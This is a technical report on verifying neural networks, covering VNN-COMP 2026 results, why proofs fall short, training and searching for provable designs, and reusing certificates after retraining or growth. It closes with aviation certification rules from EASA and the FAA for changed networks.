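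The proof encodes a logic formula as a network. The formula is made of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. For this clause, the unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. When every input is 0 or 1, the sum of all such units is zero only if every clause holds. In-between values such as a = 0.5 could break this, so the network also needs a part that detects them. The XOR network can do this because, with the same number t in both inputs, it outputs 0 at t = 0 and t = 1 and a positive number everywhere between. Deciding whether both parts of the combined network can output zero at once is therefore equivalent to deciding whether the formula has a solution.

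NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and real networks are often much easier to verify. Even puzzles of this type are manageable at moderate sizes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set of 100 such networks, with up to 100 variables each. Four programs decided all 100 correctly.

### What verification programs could prove in 2026

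VNN-COMP is an annual contest in which the organizers run every entry on comparable rented hardware with a time limit for each problem. Thirteen programs took part in 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

| Network | Parameters | Region examined | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
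| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | all states within fixed limits | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | boxes around reworded sentences | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | ranges of flight situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | each pixel changed by up to 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | small changes to an image | 127 | 33 | 40 |
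| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | changes to between one pixel and all pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. VGG16 is the largest network in the contest, and α,β-CROWN proved every property for it, partly because some of them allow only a few pixels to change. For transformers about 2,000 times smaller, α,β-CROWN neither proved nor disproved more than a third of the properties.

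Another program, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but this result may be unreliable because ACT gave wrong answers on other test sets. The people who set the transformer problems had also removed nearly all those with known counterexamples, so a false claim of proof would have been hard to catch.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the same VGG16 problems as in 2022, so the largest network in the competition has not grown since then. A.X K2, a language model with 688 billion parameters, is about 5,000 times as large. For a model of that size, an assessor has to rely on tests and on proofs about its architecture that hold for all weights.

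#### ACAS Xu

The standard example from aviation is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Researchers trained 45 small networks to choose its advice. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft and passes them through 300 ReLU units in six layers. It then scores five options, such as a turn or "clear of conflict", and the system follows the option with the lowest score.

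Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One requires that a network never select "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. In 2017 the proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now checks four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. Three programs settled all 186 of these problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. PyRAT, from the French research agency CEA, took less than three seconds on each of the first 46.

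The ACAS Xu results also show how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple, an entry that computes linear bounds but never splits, proved only 54 of the 139 true properties. On a set of malware classifiers, though, the same program proved 120 of 121, so splitting, the computationally intensive part of the procedure, is hardly necessary for some networks.

A quarter of the ACAS Xu properties were false. Each counterexample is a specific flight situation that an engineer can examine, and it may reveal a fault in the network or a property that is too strict.

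#### Errors in the verification programs

Verification programs contain bugs too. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, 58 from nnenum and one from the winner. They counted none from Vibecheck, which came second, although two researchers had built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

Anyone can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it. A claimed proof is harder to check because it may depend on the results of thousands of subproblems. The organizers hope to eventually require verifiers to write out their proofs so that a separate, simpler program can check them. Until then, an assessor can reduce the risk of accepting a faulty proof by running two unrelated verifiers on the same property.

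### What a proof leaves out

The property may be the wrong one. The original XOR network and the alternative, y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1), both satisfy y > 0.5 near (1, 0) but disagree at (0.5, 0.5). If the correct answer there matters, someone has to know it and write it down as a further property, because no verifier can supply it.

A certificate also doesn't cover inputs outside its region, which are usually the great majority. If an engineer certifies a box of radius 0.1 around each of the four XOR inputs, the boxes cover one ninth of the square from −0.1 to 1.1. With n input variables and a box around each combination of 0s and 1s, the share is (1/3)^n, which for ten variables is less than 0.002%. Certificates for image classifiers typically cover tiny changes to particular photographs, so a new photograph taken in fog lies outside all of them.

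Proofs can cover much more in low-dimensional control problems. The safety certificates in the competition table are for systems with two to six state variables, and their proofs cover every permitted state. ACAS Xu falls in between, with proofs that cover large parts of its input space.

Even describing the right region is difficult for text. In the sentence problems, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network classifies the list. The region is the smallest box that contains the lists for a sentence and its automatically generated rewordings. Some points in the box may match no sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside it. The proof also covers only the small network, not the language model.

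Most proofs treat the network's numbers as exact, but chips round them. In the XOR example, the true minimum of 0.8 is far enough above 0.5 that rounding cannot matter, but results close to a boundary can change from one chip or program library to another. The organizers of VNN-COMP 2026 therefore fixed the software version used to check counterexamples. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) treats the network as a C program and accounts for rounding. The largest network in its 912 test problems has 170,000 parameters.

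### How the design affects provability

Bounds get looser with depth. The chain from the discussion of width and depth, in which each copy of the XOR network feeds both inputs of the next, shows how quickly this happens when the chain's inputs stay within 0.1 of (1, 0).

| Copies | Interval bounds on the output | True range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| 2 | −2.0 to 2.4 | 0 to 0.4 |
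| 3 | −7.6 to 4.8 | 0 to 0.8 |

Each copy starts from the previous copy's loose bounds and loosens them further. Loose bounds also create extra work for a verifier. In the second copy, h2 is on for every input in the region, but the bounds are too loose to prove it, so the verifier has to treat h2 as unstable.

A wider network has more units that may be unstable. Ladner and colleagues compared standard and wider versions of a seven-layer image network, both trained to withstand changes of 2/255 to every pixel. They gave the verifier α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

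| | Standard width | Wider |
|---|---|---|
| Images classified correctly | 83.54% | 85.37% |
| Correct, and proved correct under every permitted change | 66.04% | 60.28% |
| Undecided after 1,000 seconds | 6.58% | 14.33% |

The wider network may be no less robust than the standard one, although it looks less robust. If every undecided case were safe, the wider network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. A designer who wants certificates may therefore prefer the standard network even if the wider one is just as safe. For networks trained to withstand changes of 8/255, extra width barely changed the number of undecided cases.

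The activation function affects how hard a network is to verify. A ReLU unit has only two cases, each a straight line, but a verifier has to cut the range of a smooth function such as the sigmoid into smaller and smaller pieces. Transformers add several other non-linear operations. The team that built the transformer problems used only two or three layers and replaced layer normalization, which depends on each input, with batch normalization, which is a fixed scaling and shift in a frozen network. The competition also included traffic-sign classifiers that round values to +1 or −1. No program proved any of their 45 properties, though α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36.

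Some networks are designed to make proofs fast. A two-level lattice network computes several linear functions, takes the minimum within each of several groups, and outputs the largest of those minimums. Specialized algorithms exploit this structure. However, the competition's lattice networks have only two inputs, and general-purpose verifiers also settled all 32 problems. The competition results therefore do not show that the special design is needed.

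Whether a program can prove a property depends on the network's structure as well as the function it computes. ReluSplitter, from George Mason University, rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but some stable units become unstable. On a set of original and rewritten networks with 96 true properties, the two leading programs proved all 96, while one weaker program proved 58. Function-preserving growth can also add unstable units. For example, copying h2 in the XOR network leaves the output unchanged but replaces one unstable unit with two.

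### Training for provability

The alternative XOR weights show that training can make a property easier to prove without changing the network's design. For inputs within 0.1 of (1, 0), x1 − x2 lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so one hidden unit is always on and the other is always off. Interval bounds then give the exact range of y, 0.8 to 1.2, which proves the property without a split. With the original weights, the crease of h2 passes through (1, 0), so h2 is unstable however small the region around that point is.

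*Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to train networks to have few unstable units. For each training example, a program searches for a nearby input that changes the pattern of hidden-unit activity as much as possible, and the loss function penalizes the difference between the two patterns. Because on/off states are not differentiable, the program measures the patterns' similarity with a smooth formula. On image networks of 160,000 to 2.4 million parameters, this sped up verification by up to 450%. The paper reports that accuracy held up, but that a stricter penalty can lower it.

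Certified training optimizes for provability more directly. At every step it computes bounds for a region around each example and includes the worst output they allow in the loss, so gradient descent tightens the bounds while fitting the data. The seven-layer networks above come from a method of this type, and they are less accurate than ordinary networks. The standard-width one reaches 83.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with about 97% for ordinary networks from the DARTS search space. When the permitted change is 8/255, its accuracy falls to 57.2%, and only 35.5% of images are both classified correctly and proved robust. The designs also differ, so not all of the gap comes from the training method.

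Surviving attacks is an easier goal than provability. *GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) grew an image network while training it on deliberately altered pictures. Accuracy under a standard attack rose from 51.70% to 56.94%. A version that ended with the same architecture as the fixed network reached 56.52%, so the order in which units were added seems to have mattered. But a failed attack does not prove that all attacks would fail. On a VNN-COMP test set with deliberately hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN reported valid counterexamples to 45 of the 60 properties, while SuperSimple's gradient-based attack found none.

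### Searching for provable designs

A search can reward provability in its score, just as it can reward speed on a phone. Hosseini, Yang and Xie (2020), in *DSRNA*, extended DARTS in this way. Their search chooses the architecture scores α to minimize

L_val(w*, α) − γ·R(w*, α)

where L_val is the validation loss, w* are the trained weights, R measures robustness and γ sets how much robustness counts. One version of R comes from linear bounds. The program computes bounds for each candidate operation, multiplies them by the operation's share in the mixture and combines them through the network. The result changes smoothly with α, so gradient descent can improve it.

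These bounds are slow to compute in a large search space, so the other version of R uses the slopes of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Small slopes mean that a small change to the input has little effect. This is only an estimate, because slopes can change within the region. For example, the XOR network's output and slopes are all 0 at (−0.05, −0.05), which suggests that small changes to the input won't affect the output, but at (0.05, 0.05) the output is 0.1.

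Hosseini and colleagues report that their designs had much higher certified bounds than designs from earlier robust searches and were also more accurate on unaltered images. This suggests that the choice of design can recover some of the accuracy lost in robust training. The search does not certify the finished network, because the bounds computed during it apply to weights that DARTS-style methods discard.

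### What an assessor should ask about a searched design

Once a network is frozen, a verifier treats it the same way whether a person or an architecture search designed it. The verifier reads one file with the layers and weights and another with the property to be proved.

Test scores are different, because a search picks winners. Suppose 1,000 candidates all have a true accuracy of 95%, and each takes the same test of 10,000 cases. By chance alone, their scores spread around 95% with a standard deviation of

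√(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000) ≈ 0.22 percentage points

The highest of 1,000 such scores lies on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore scores about 95.7%, which is 0.7 points too high, although it is no better than the rest. With 10 candidates the inflation would be about 0.3 points, and with a million about 1.1. (These figures assume that the candidates make unrelated errors. Similar networks tend to fail on the same cases, which reduces the inflation.)

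Selection distorts the measured rate of rare failures far more than an error of 0.7 points would suggest. If every candidate fails dangerously in 0.1% of cases, and each is expected to fail ten times in the test, the luckiest of 1,000 candidates would typically fail only once or twice. Its failure rate would appear five to ten times lower than it is.

The remedy is to test the winner on cases that were not used in the search, the choice among finalists or any later tuning. Its earlier luck does not carry over to these cases, so its expected score is its true 95%, with a margin of error of about 0.4 points for 10,000 cases. An assessor should ask how many candidates the developers compared and which data they used, and should preferably keep the final test cases from them. If a developer fails the test, changes the design and retakes the same test, the test becomes part of the selection process,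 so each new attempt needs fresh cases.

The same care applies to the percentage of test images with a certificate. Each proof remains valid no matter how many candidates the search rejected. But if the search chose the design with the most proofs on a set of images, the percentage on those images overestimates the percentage on new ones, so the assessor needs to measure it again on images the search never used.

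## Carrying a proof over to a retrained or enlarged network

A certificate applies only to the exact network that was verified, but developers rarely leave a network unchanged. They can prove the property again from scratch, but this may take as long as the first proof did and may be needed after every update. Part of the old proof often still applies, and how much depends mainly on how far the update has moved the network's outputs within the certified region.

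### Three changes to the XOR network

The certificate for the XOR network states that y stays above 0.5 for all inputs within 0.1 of (1, 0). The proved minimum was 0.8, which leaves a margin of 0.3.

Suppose an engineer grows the network by copying h2 to a new unit h3 and halving the output weight, so that y = h1 − h2 − h3. The function is the same, so the certificate carries over without any calculation. A new proof could take more computation than before, though, because h2 and h3 are both unstable and have four on/off combinations, where h2 alone had two. In this example, the copies switch on together, so two of the combinations never occur, and linear bounds still prove the property without a split. But if the engineer copies all ten unstable units of a larger network, the number of combinations rises from 1,024 to about a million, and a verifier may fail to rule out most of them, even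 though they are impossible.

If the enlarged network then trains briefly and the output weight of h3 moves from −1 to −1.2, the new output equals the old one minus 0.2·h3. Since h3 never exceeds 0.2 in the region, y falls by at most 0.04. The proved minimum becomes 0.76, and the property still holds.

Longer training can use up the margin. Suppose that training, again starting from the exact copy, lowers the output weight of h1 from 1 to 0.7 and raises that of h3 from −1 to −0.5. The first change can lower y by up to 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36. The second can only raise y, but at some inputs it adds nothing, so the lower bound on y is 0.8 − 0.36 = 0.44. This is too low to prove that y stays above the limit of 0.5. A new proof, split at x1 + x2 = 1, shows that the minimum is 0.54, so the property holds. If the weight of h3 had stayed at −1, the true minimum would have been 0.44 and the property would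 have been false. The subtraction gives 0.44 for both networks, so a new proof is needed to determine whether the property holds.

### When exact growth is slightly inexact

The first case assumes that growth leaves the function exactly unchanged, but computers have to round some numbers. Splitting a weight of −2 between two copies gives each −1, which a computer can store exactly, but splitting it among three gives each −2/3, which has to be rounded.

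Khemais proves that inserting a gated block leaves every bit of the output unchanged under certain conditions. One is that no value passing the block is a negative zero, because computers store negative zero differently from ordinary zero, and adding the block's own zero turns the first into the second. Another is that the chip does the sums in the same order as before, and some graphics chips may change that order. Khemais tested whether the output stays identical on an ordinary processor with 32-bit numbers, but has not yet repeated the test on graphics chips or with the 16-bit numbers common in language models.

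Normalization in a widened layer can cause much larger errors than rounding. The engineer treats any such error as a small retraining, bounding its effect on the output and subtracting that bound from the margin. A rounding error of a few millionths is harmless when the margin is 0.3, but it could matter for a property that the network only just satisfies.

### Reusing the bounds of each layer

In a deep network, a changed weight affects every later layer, so one multiplication no longer settles the matter. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, reuse the limits that the original proof established for each layer:

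1. Store the limits on every layer's values.
2. For each layer of the new network, assume that its inputs lie within the stored limits of the layer before, and check that its outputs lie within its own.
3. Check that the last layer's outputs are safe.

If all the checks succeed, the property holds for the new network. Each check involves a single layer, so a computer can run them all at once.

Interval bounds prove y > 0.3 for the XOR network but are too loose to prove y > 0.5. The stored limits are 0.8 to 1.2 for h1 and 0 to 0.2 for h2 and h3. The brief training above leaves the hidden layer unchanged, and the layer passes its check. The output is at least 0.8 − 0.2 − 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.36, so the proof that y > 0.3 carries over.

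The checks can also fail for harmless reasons. If the bias of h1 rises to 0.01, the highest value of h1 becomes 1.21, just outside the stored limit. Cheng and Yan widen the limits of that layer and recompute the following ones until the values fit inside the stored limits again. In the worst case they never do, and the verifier has to start over. Exact calculations over two layers at a time can avoid some of these failures, because stored limits are often wider than necessary. In one small example, the stored limit on a unit was 12, but the unit could reach at most 6.2.

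Developers may also need to extend the certified region when a product receives inputs they had not expected, and a bound on how fast the output can change helps with this. In the original XOR network, y never changes by more than x1 + x2 does. Extending the region from 0.1 to 0.15 in each input moves x1 + x2 at most 0.1 beyond its old range, so y is still at least 0.7.

Cheng and Yan tested these ideas on a one-tenth-scale vehicle that used a camera to follow a track. Across four successive rounds of fine-tuning, checking the new network took between 4% and 38% of the original verification time, counting only the slowest of the parallel checks. When the input region was extended and the weights were unchanged, checking took 0.2% to 5%. The property still held every time, so the experiment does not show how the method performs when a check fails. The experiment covered only the layers after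 the convolutions because verifiers could not handle the whole network. The convolution weights stayed frozen during fine-tuning.

### Reusing the branching tree

Branch and bound also produces a tree of cases, such as "h2 off" and "h2 on". Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, reuse the tree in a program called IVAN:

1. Verify the original network, and record each split and how much it improved the bounds.
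2. Remove the splits that helped little.
3. Compute bounds for the new network in each remaining case.
4. Where these are too loose, split further, favoring units whose splits worked well before.

Together, the cases cover every input in the region whatever the weights are, and IVAN computes new bounds for each case. A poorly chosen tree therefore slows verification but cannot lead to a false proof.

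Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on networks of 300 to 9,508 units after rounding their weights to 16 or 8 bits. On the image classifiers, it was 1.9 to 4.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch at 16 bits and 1.3 to 2.0 times as fast at 8 bits, where rounding changes the weights more. In the best case, it cut the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. Easy properties took slightly longer with IVAN, and reusing the tree without removing any splits slowed one set of problems by a third.

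If only the last layer changes, a formula gives a size of change at which the old tree is certain to work. For the grown XOR network, it is the margin divided by the greatest possible length of the list (h1, h2, h3), or

0.3 / √(1.2² + 0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.24

The move from −1 to −1.2 has size 0.2 and falls within this limit. (The weight of h3 alone could fall by almost 1.5 before the property failed, but the formula has to allow for the worst combination of changes to all three weights.)

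IVAN requires both networks to have the same architecture, since the tree refers to individual units. If h3 were an exact copy of h2, it would cause little trouble, because h3 would be off whenever h2 is off. But if training moves the bias of h3 to −0.99, h3 is on and h2 is off when x1 + x2 lies between 0.99 and 1, so the old case "h2 off" leaves h3 unstable.

Conclusions from inside the tree are harder to transfer than the splits. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a verifier that records which combinations of unit states it has ruled out and skips them in later problems. This is sound when the later problem uses the same network and only narrows the earlier one, for instance to a smaller region. If the region grows or the network is retrained, the verifier may have to check those combinations again.

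### Comparing the old network with the new one

A verifier can also prove that two networks give nearly the same output throughout a region. Every certified property with a large enough margin then carries over without being proved again, which is convenient when there are hundreds of them.

Verifying the two networks separately and subtracting the results gives a loose bound on their difference. Interval bounds put the output of the original XOR network between 0.4 and 1.2, and the output of the briefly trained one between 0.36 and 1.2. From these figures alone, the outputs could differ by as much as 0.84. *NeuroDiff* (2020) describes a program that instead tracks the difference between matching units, layer by layer. In the XOR example the hidden units are identical, so the difference in output is −0.2·h3, which lies between −0.04 and 0.

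This approach suits a network that has been compressed or trained slightly differently, because its units still correspond to the old ones. Older methods can compare networks with different structures by encoding both in one large optimization problem. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that one such method handled two digit classifiers with a total of 84 ReLU units.

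For classifiers, the natural requirement is that both networks assign each input the same class. This is hard to prove because a tiny difference can change the class wherever two classes are nearly tied. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) reports that tracking differences between the networks does not help with this requirement. It proposes a weaker requirement that accounts for the network's confidence. A verifier can prove this one more efficiently, and it may hold over large parts of the input space.

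### Retraining within limits

The methods so far check a network after someone has changed it. Training can instead take the certificates into account from the start, and this is where researchers have tested grown networks. Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, store an interval for each unit with every proved property, then proceed as follows:

1. Add new units that receive values from the old ones but send none back.
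2. Generate a few examples inside each certified region, label them with the old network and mix them into the new training data.
3. During training, penalize values that leave their stored intervals, and penalize changes to the old weights.
4. Check the certificates, and verify again any property whose certificate no longer holds.
5. If that fails, shift the biases of the units responsible until their values return to the intervals, widening the intervals first where the property allows it.

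Freezing the old units would not protect every certificate. When a network is extended from classifying five digits to classifying ten, it gains five new scores that could be higher than the old ones.

Pham and Sun trained one network on the digits 0 to 4 and another on five classes of CIFAR-10 photographs, and obtained 25 certificates for each. They then doubled every hidden layer, from 25 to 50 units in the first network and from 250 to 500 in the second, and taught both networks the other five classes. Ordinary retraining invalidated all 50 certificates, while Pham and Sun's method preserved them and added little to the training time.

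Adding the generated examples to ordinary retraining also preserved all 50, so the rest of the method was hardly necessary in this test. Across all the experiments, only one network needed the bias shift. It was an ACAS Xu network that had not been enlarged, and its accuracy fell from 86.2% to 85.2%.

The networks kept their certificates but lost general accuracy. After it grew, the digit network was 74.7% accurate on all ten digits, compared with 98.8% on the first five before, and the photograph network reached only 33.0%. With a fifth of the original training data mixed in, the digit network reached 93.2% and the photograph network 39.8%.

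In another test, the digit network grew four times, learning two more digits each time. It kept all 25 of its original certificates, but at the end it recognized none of the digits from 2 to 7. The certificates covered small changes to images of 0 and 1, so they could remain valid despite that failure.

#### Certifying a range of weights

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, certify a region of weights instead of inputs. They surround the current weights with a box and use interval bounds to find the lowest accuracy on the original task that any weights in the box could give. They then use optimization to enlarge the box while keeping this accuracy above a chosen limit. The guarantee holds for later training on any data with any algorithm, provided developers move each weight that leaves the box back to its edge.

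If only the three output weights of the grown XOR network may change, each by at most r, the output falls by at most r × (1.2 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 1.6·r. With r = 0.18, the fall is at most 0.288, which is within the margin. If training would move the weight on h3 to −1.2, the weight stops at −1.18, although −1.2 would have been safe. The box excludes some harmless updates because every combination of weights inside it must be safe.

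The guarantee in the experiments concerns average accuracy, not every input in a region, and it needs an allowance for the limited number of test examples. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, this is about 1.2 percentage points. Interval bounds also loosen with depth, so the early layers of a deep network can hardly change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues adjusted all the weights only in a small digit classifier. For an 18-layer image network, they updated the last layer after the first task, and for language models, they trained a single layer on top of frozen ones.

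A network can learn little within a box that is large in directions that don't help with the new task. In one digit test, accuracy on the second task was 20% with the standard box and 73% when the researchers used some data from that task to decide which weights should have room to change. This helps only developers who know roughly what the next update is for. *SafeAdapt* (2026) extends the method to reinforcement learning, where the box preserves the safety of a policy on its original task during later training.

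### Protecting a system in use

In two papers from 2026, researchers leave most of a deployed system alone and limit or confine the change. Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez (2026), in *Reference-Tail Trust*, add learned corrections inside a frozen graph network, which passes information along the links between items, such as citations between papers. On each call, a checker bounds the effect of the corrections on the final prediction. The new probability of every class must be at least

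e^(−H) × (old probability)

where H is a budget fixed in advance. With H = 0.05, a class at 90% cannot fall below 85.6%. If the checker cannot confirm this, the system returns the old network's prediction.

On a large set of research papers, the corrections lowered the average loss by 0.0065 and made each call take 1.42 times as long. A simpler correction to the output alone, under the same limit, lowered the loss by 0.0056 and made each call take 1.25 times as long. The improvement is small, but the protection does not depend on how good the corrections are. Because the protection is relative to the old network, it also limits how far an update can correct that network's mistakes.

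In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider a controller that meets a new obstacle. Its original certificate is a second network, B, which assigns a number to every state of the system. B is at most 0 in the starting states and above 0 in the unsafe ones, and no step of the controller can take the system from a state where B is at most 0 to one where B is above 0. The new obstacle creates unsafe states where B may still be below 0.

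The program draws a box around the obstacle and leaves the controller and B unchanged outside it. Inside the box, it first adjusts only the last layer of a copy of B. If that fails, it also adjusts the controller, and if that fails too, it retrains both for the box alone. It then checks that the system stays safe when crossing the edge of the box.

The method dealt with five new obstacles in each of four small control problems. Retraining the whole system succeeded within two hours only for the first obstacle, and only in three of the problems. The reported average speed-up of 17.3 times comes from those three cases, in which the repair was about 22, 26 and 3.5 times as fast as retraining. After five obstacles, the controllers earned on average 16.2% less reward than the original ones. When Lv and colleagues made the margin around the obstacle 40% narrower than the default, the repair failed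 in both problems for which they give detailed results.

### What researchers have shown for grown networks

| Method | Must the architecture stay the same? | Largest network tested |
|---|---|---|
| Stored layer bounds | yes | final layers of a model vehicle's camera network |
| Stored branching tree | yes | 9,508 units |
| Comparison as one optimization problem | no | 84 ReLU units in two networks together |
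| Box of permitted weights | yes | 18 layers, with only the last one adjustable after the first task |
| Certified continual learning | no, it can add units | 1,500 hidden units after growth |

Of these methods, only certified continual learning has kept certificates valid while a network grew. The larger of its two networks grew from about 0.9 million parameters to 1.9 million. Both were plain, fully connected networks that gained width but no layers, and each network's certificates covered tiny changes to 25 images. Khemais inserted a transformer block without changing the model's output, but the model had only four blocks and no certified property.

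Methods that require a fixed architecture could still be useful after a network grows. An engineer could enlarge the network without changing its function, extend the old proof to the new units before any further training, and treat that training as a change of weights within the larger architecture. The XOR network went through these steps in its first two cases. None of these studies tests the sequence on a network of practical size.

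Exact growth can save an assessor some work even for a large language model, which has no certificate of its whole behavior to carry over. If the enlarged model gives bit-for-bit the same outputs as the original on the same hardware, the old test results remain valid until training resumes.

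## What aviation, medical and EU product rules require when a network changes

Evidence that still holds after a change helps a manufacturer only if the regulator accepts it. European aviation guidance, US medical device rules and the EU's AI Act all deal with changes to an approved network. They differ most on whether a network may keep learning in service, and they contain little about new architectures.

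### Why aviation traces code to requirements

Developers of conventional aviation software start from written requirements. They must connect what the software does to those requirements and show by testing that it meets each one, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains. Engineers also measure coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, because if tests written from the requirements never run a line of code, either a requirement is missing or the line has no purpose and might do harm.

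Test coverage is weak evidence that a neural network works correctly. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input exercises all the units to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. In the small XOR network, the input (1, 1) turns on both hidden units and uses every weight. A network with both output weights at zero would also pass that test, although it outputs 0 for every input.

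Tracing also fails. The output weight of −2 in the XOR network is there to cancel the count when both inputs are on, but nobody can give such a reason for each of the millions of weights in an image classifier. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from SAE International and EUROCAE, the two bodies writing an industry standard for machine learning in aviation, lists this as a gap in current certification: the machine develops the detailed design, and engineers cannot trace it directly to the system's purpose.

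### What learning assurance puts in its place

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes "learning assurance" to fill the gap. Developers no longer have to justify each line. They have to show that they found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the resulting network performs well enough on inputs it has not seen. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which is Issue 02 of the agency's AI Concept Paper, arranges the work in steps:

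1. **Requirements.** The developer states what the network must do and the conditions in which it will do it, such as weather, brightness and camera quality. EASA calls these conditions the operational design domain.
2. **Data.** The developer collects examples that represent those conditions and divides them into separate training, validation and test sets.
3. **Learning plan.** The developer describes the architecture and sets out requirements for choosing the type of model, the activation functions, the loss function and the training settings. This is where the architecture is chosen.
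4. **Training and validation.** If performance falls short, the developer may change the settings or even the type of model and train again. The developer must also justify the type of model as complex enough to fit the task but not so complex that results vary widely with the training data.
5. **Verification.** The developer measures the trained network on the test set and checks that it copes with noise, rare cases and adverse conditions.
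6. **Freezing.** The developer records a description of the final model. Software then turns the weights into constants and removes the parts needed only for training.
7. **Implementation.** The developer converts the frozen network for the onboard computer and checks that its behavior has survived the conversion.

The architecture can therefore still change in step 4, and an automated search would fit there or in step 3. EASA warns that if the test in step 5 goes badly and the developer returns to an earlier step, the test set may no longer be valid and the developer may need a new one. Designs found by automated search need the same precaution.

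#### Evidence that depends on the architecture alone

One of the objectives asks for a limit on how much worse the network may do in operation than in training. EASA gives a classic formula as an example:

G < √[(d·ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

G is the gap between the two error rates, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. The VC dimension of the hypothesis class, d, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For a single threshold unit with two inputs, d is 3. The unit can divide three suitably placed points in any way, but it can't make some divisions of four points, such as XOR. With 10,000 examples and δ at 5%, the gap is less than about 5.4 percentage points.

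This limit holds for every setting of the weights, so it remains valid if the developer retrains the same design on another 10,000 examples drawn from the same conditions. Few other items in the guidance remain as fully valid after the weights change. A wider network generally has a larger d, so the developer must recalculate the limit.

The formula is of little use for large networks. If d is one million, a developer needs about 3.5 billion examples to bring the gap down to five points. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for neural networks, and suggests calculating a different limit from a large test set. This limit does not depend on the model's complexity, but it applies only to the weights that the developer tested.

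#### What a developer must repeat

EASA lists four kinds of change to an approved model and marks which objectives apply again. Where they do not, the developer can take credit for the earlier work. In simplified form:

| Change | Data | Architecture description and learning plan | Training results and tests | Onboard implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New place of use, such as another airport | repeat | credit | repeat | repeat |
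| New function, such as detecting drones | repeat | repeat | repeat | repeat |
| New version of the training software | credit | repeat | repeat | repeat |
| New onboard computer | credit | credit | credit | repeat |

(A few final checks apply in every case.)

The first row comes closest to a change of weights within one design. The developer can reuse the description of the architecture but must produce new training results, new tests and a new justification for the type of model.

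The table has no row for a new architecture. If the task and training data stay the same, the closest match is the third row, so a developer could probably reuse the data but would have to repeat the rest. This is an inference from the table, and EASA might decide otherwise in a particular project.

In transfer learning, a developer takes a trained network, typically keeps its early layers fixed and retrains the later ones for a related task. EASA applies all the objectives for learning and verification to the resulting network, even if part of it was frozen. This is sensible, since a network can give wrong answers even when all its old weights are unchanged.

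### Learning in service is not allowed in the air

EASA expects applicants to confirm that their system cannot learn online, meaning during operation, and at this stage will not accept applications that can. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency on its later rulemaking proposal, which keeps the restriction. Learning takes place offline, and updates reach the aircraft through controlled and documented changes. In-service monitoring checks for declining performance, but the network does not correct itself.

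The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes a similar position. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it distinguishes static "learned" AI from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting, and will at first approve only the static kind. An early case is a small Collins Aerospace network that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. It has design assurance level D, the second-lowest of five, because the pilot makes the decision. Even so, Collins had to describe the network's design, training data and test results.

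Both agencies also limit how much can depend on a network. Initially, EASA will not accept machine learning in components at the two highest levels, A and B, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

### Where the aviation documents stand

None of the main European documents was a final rule by autumn 2026. EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The notice contains draft specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which EASA presents as its response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base this work on Issue 02 of the Concept Paper. The comment period had closed by September 2026, but EASA had not yet published its responses (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal is meant to link the general framework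 to existing aviation rules.

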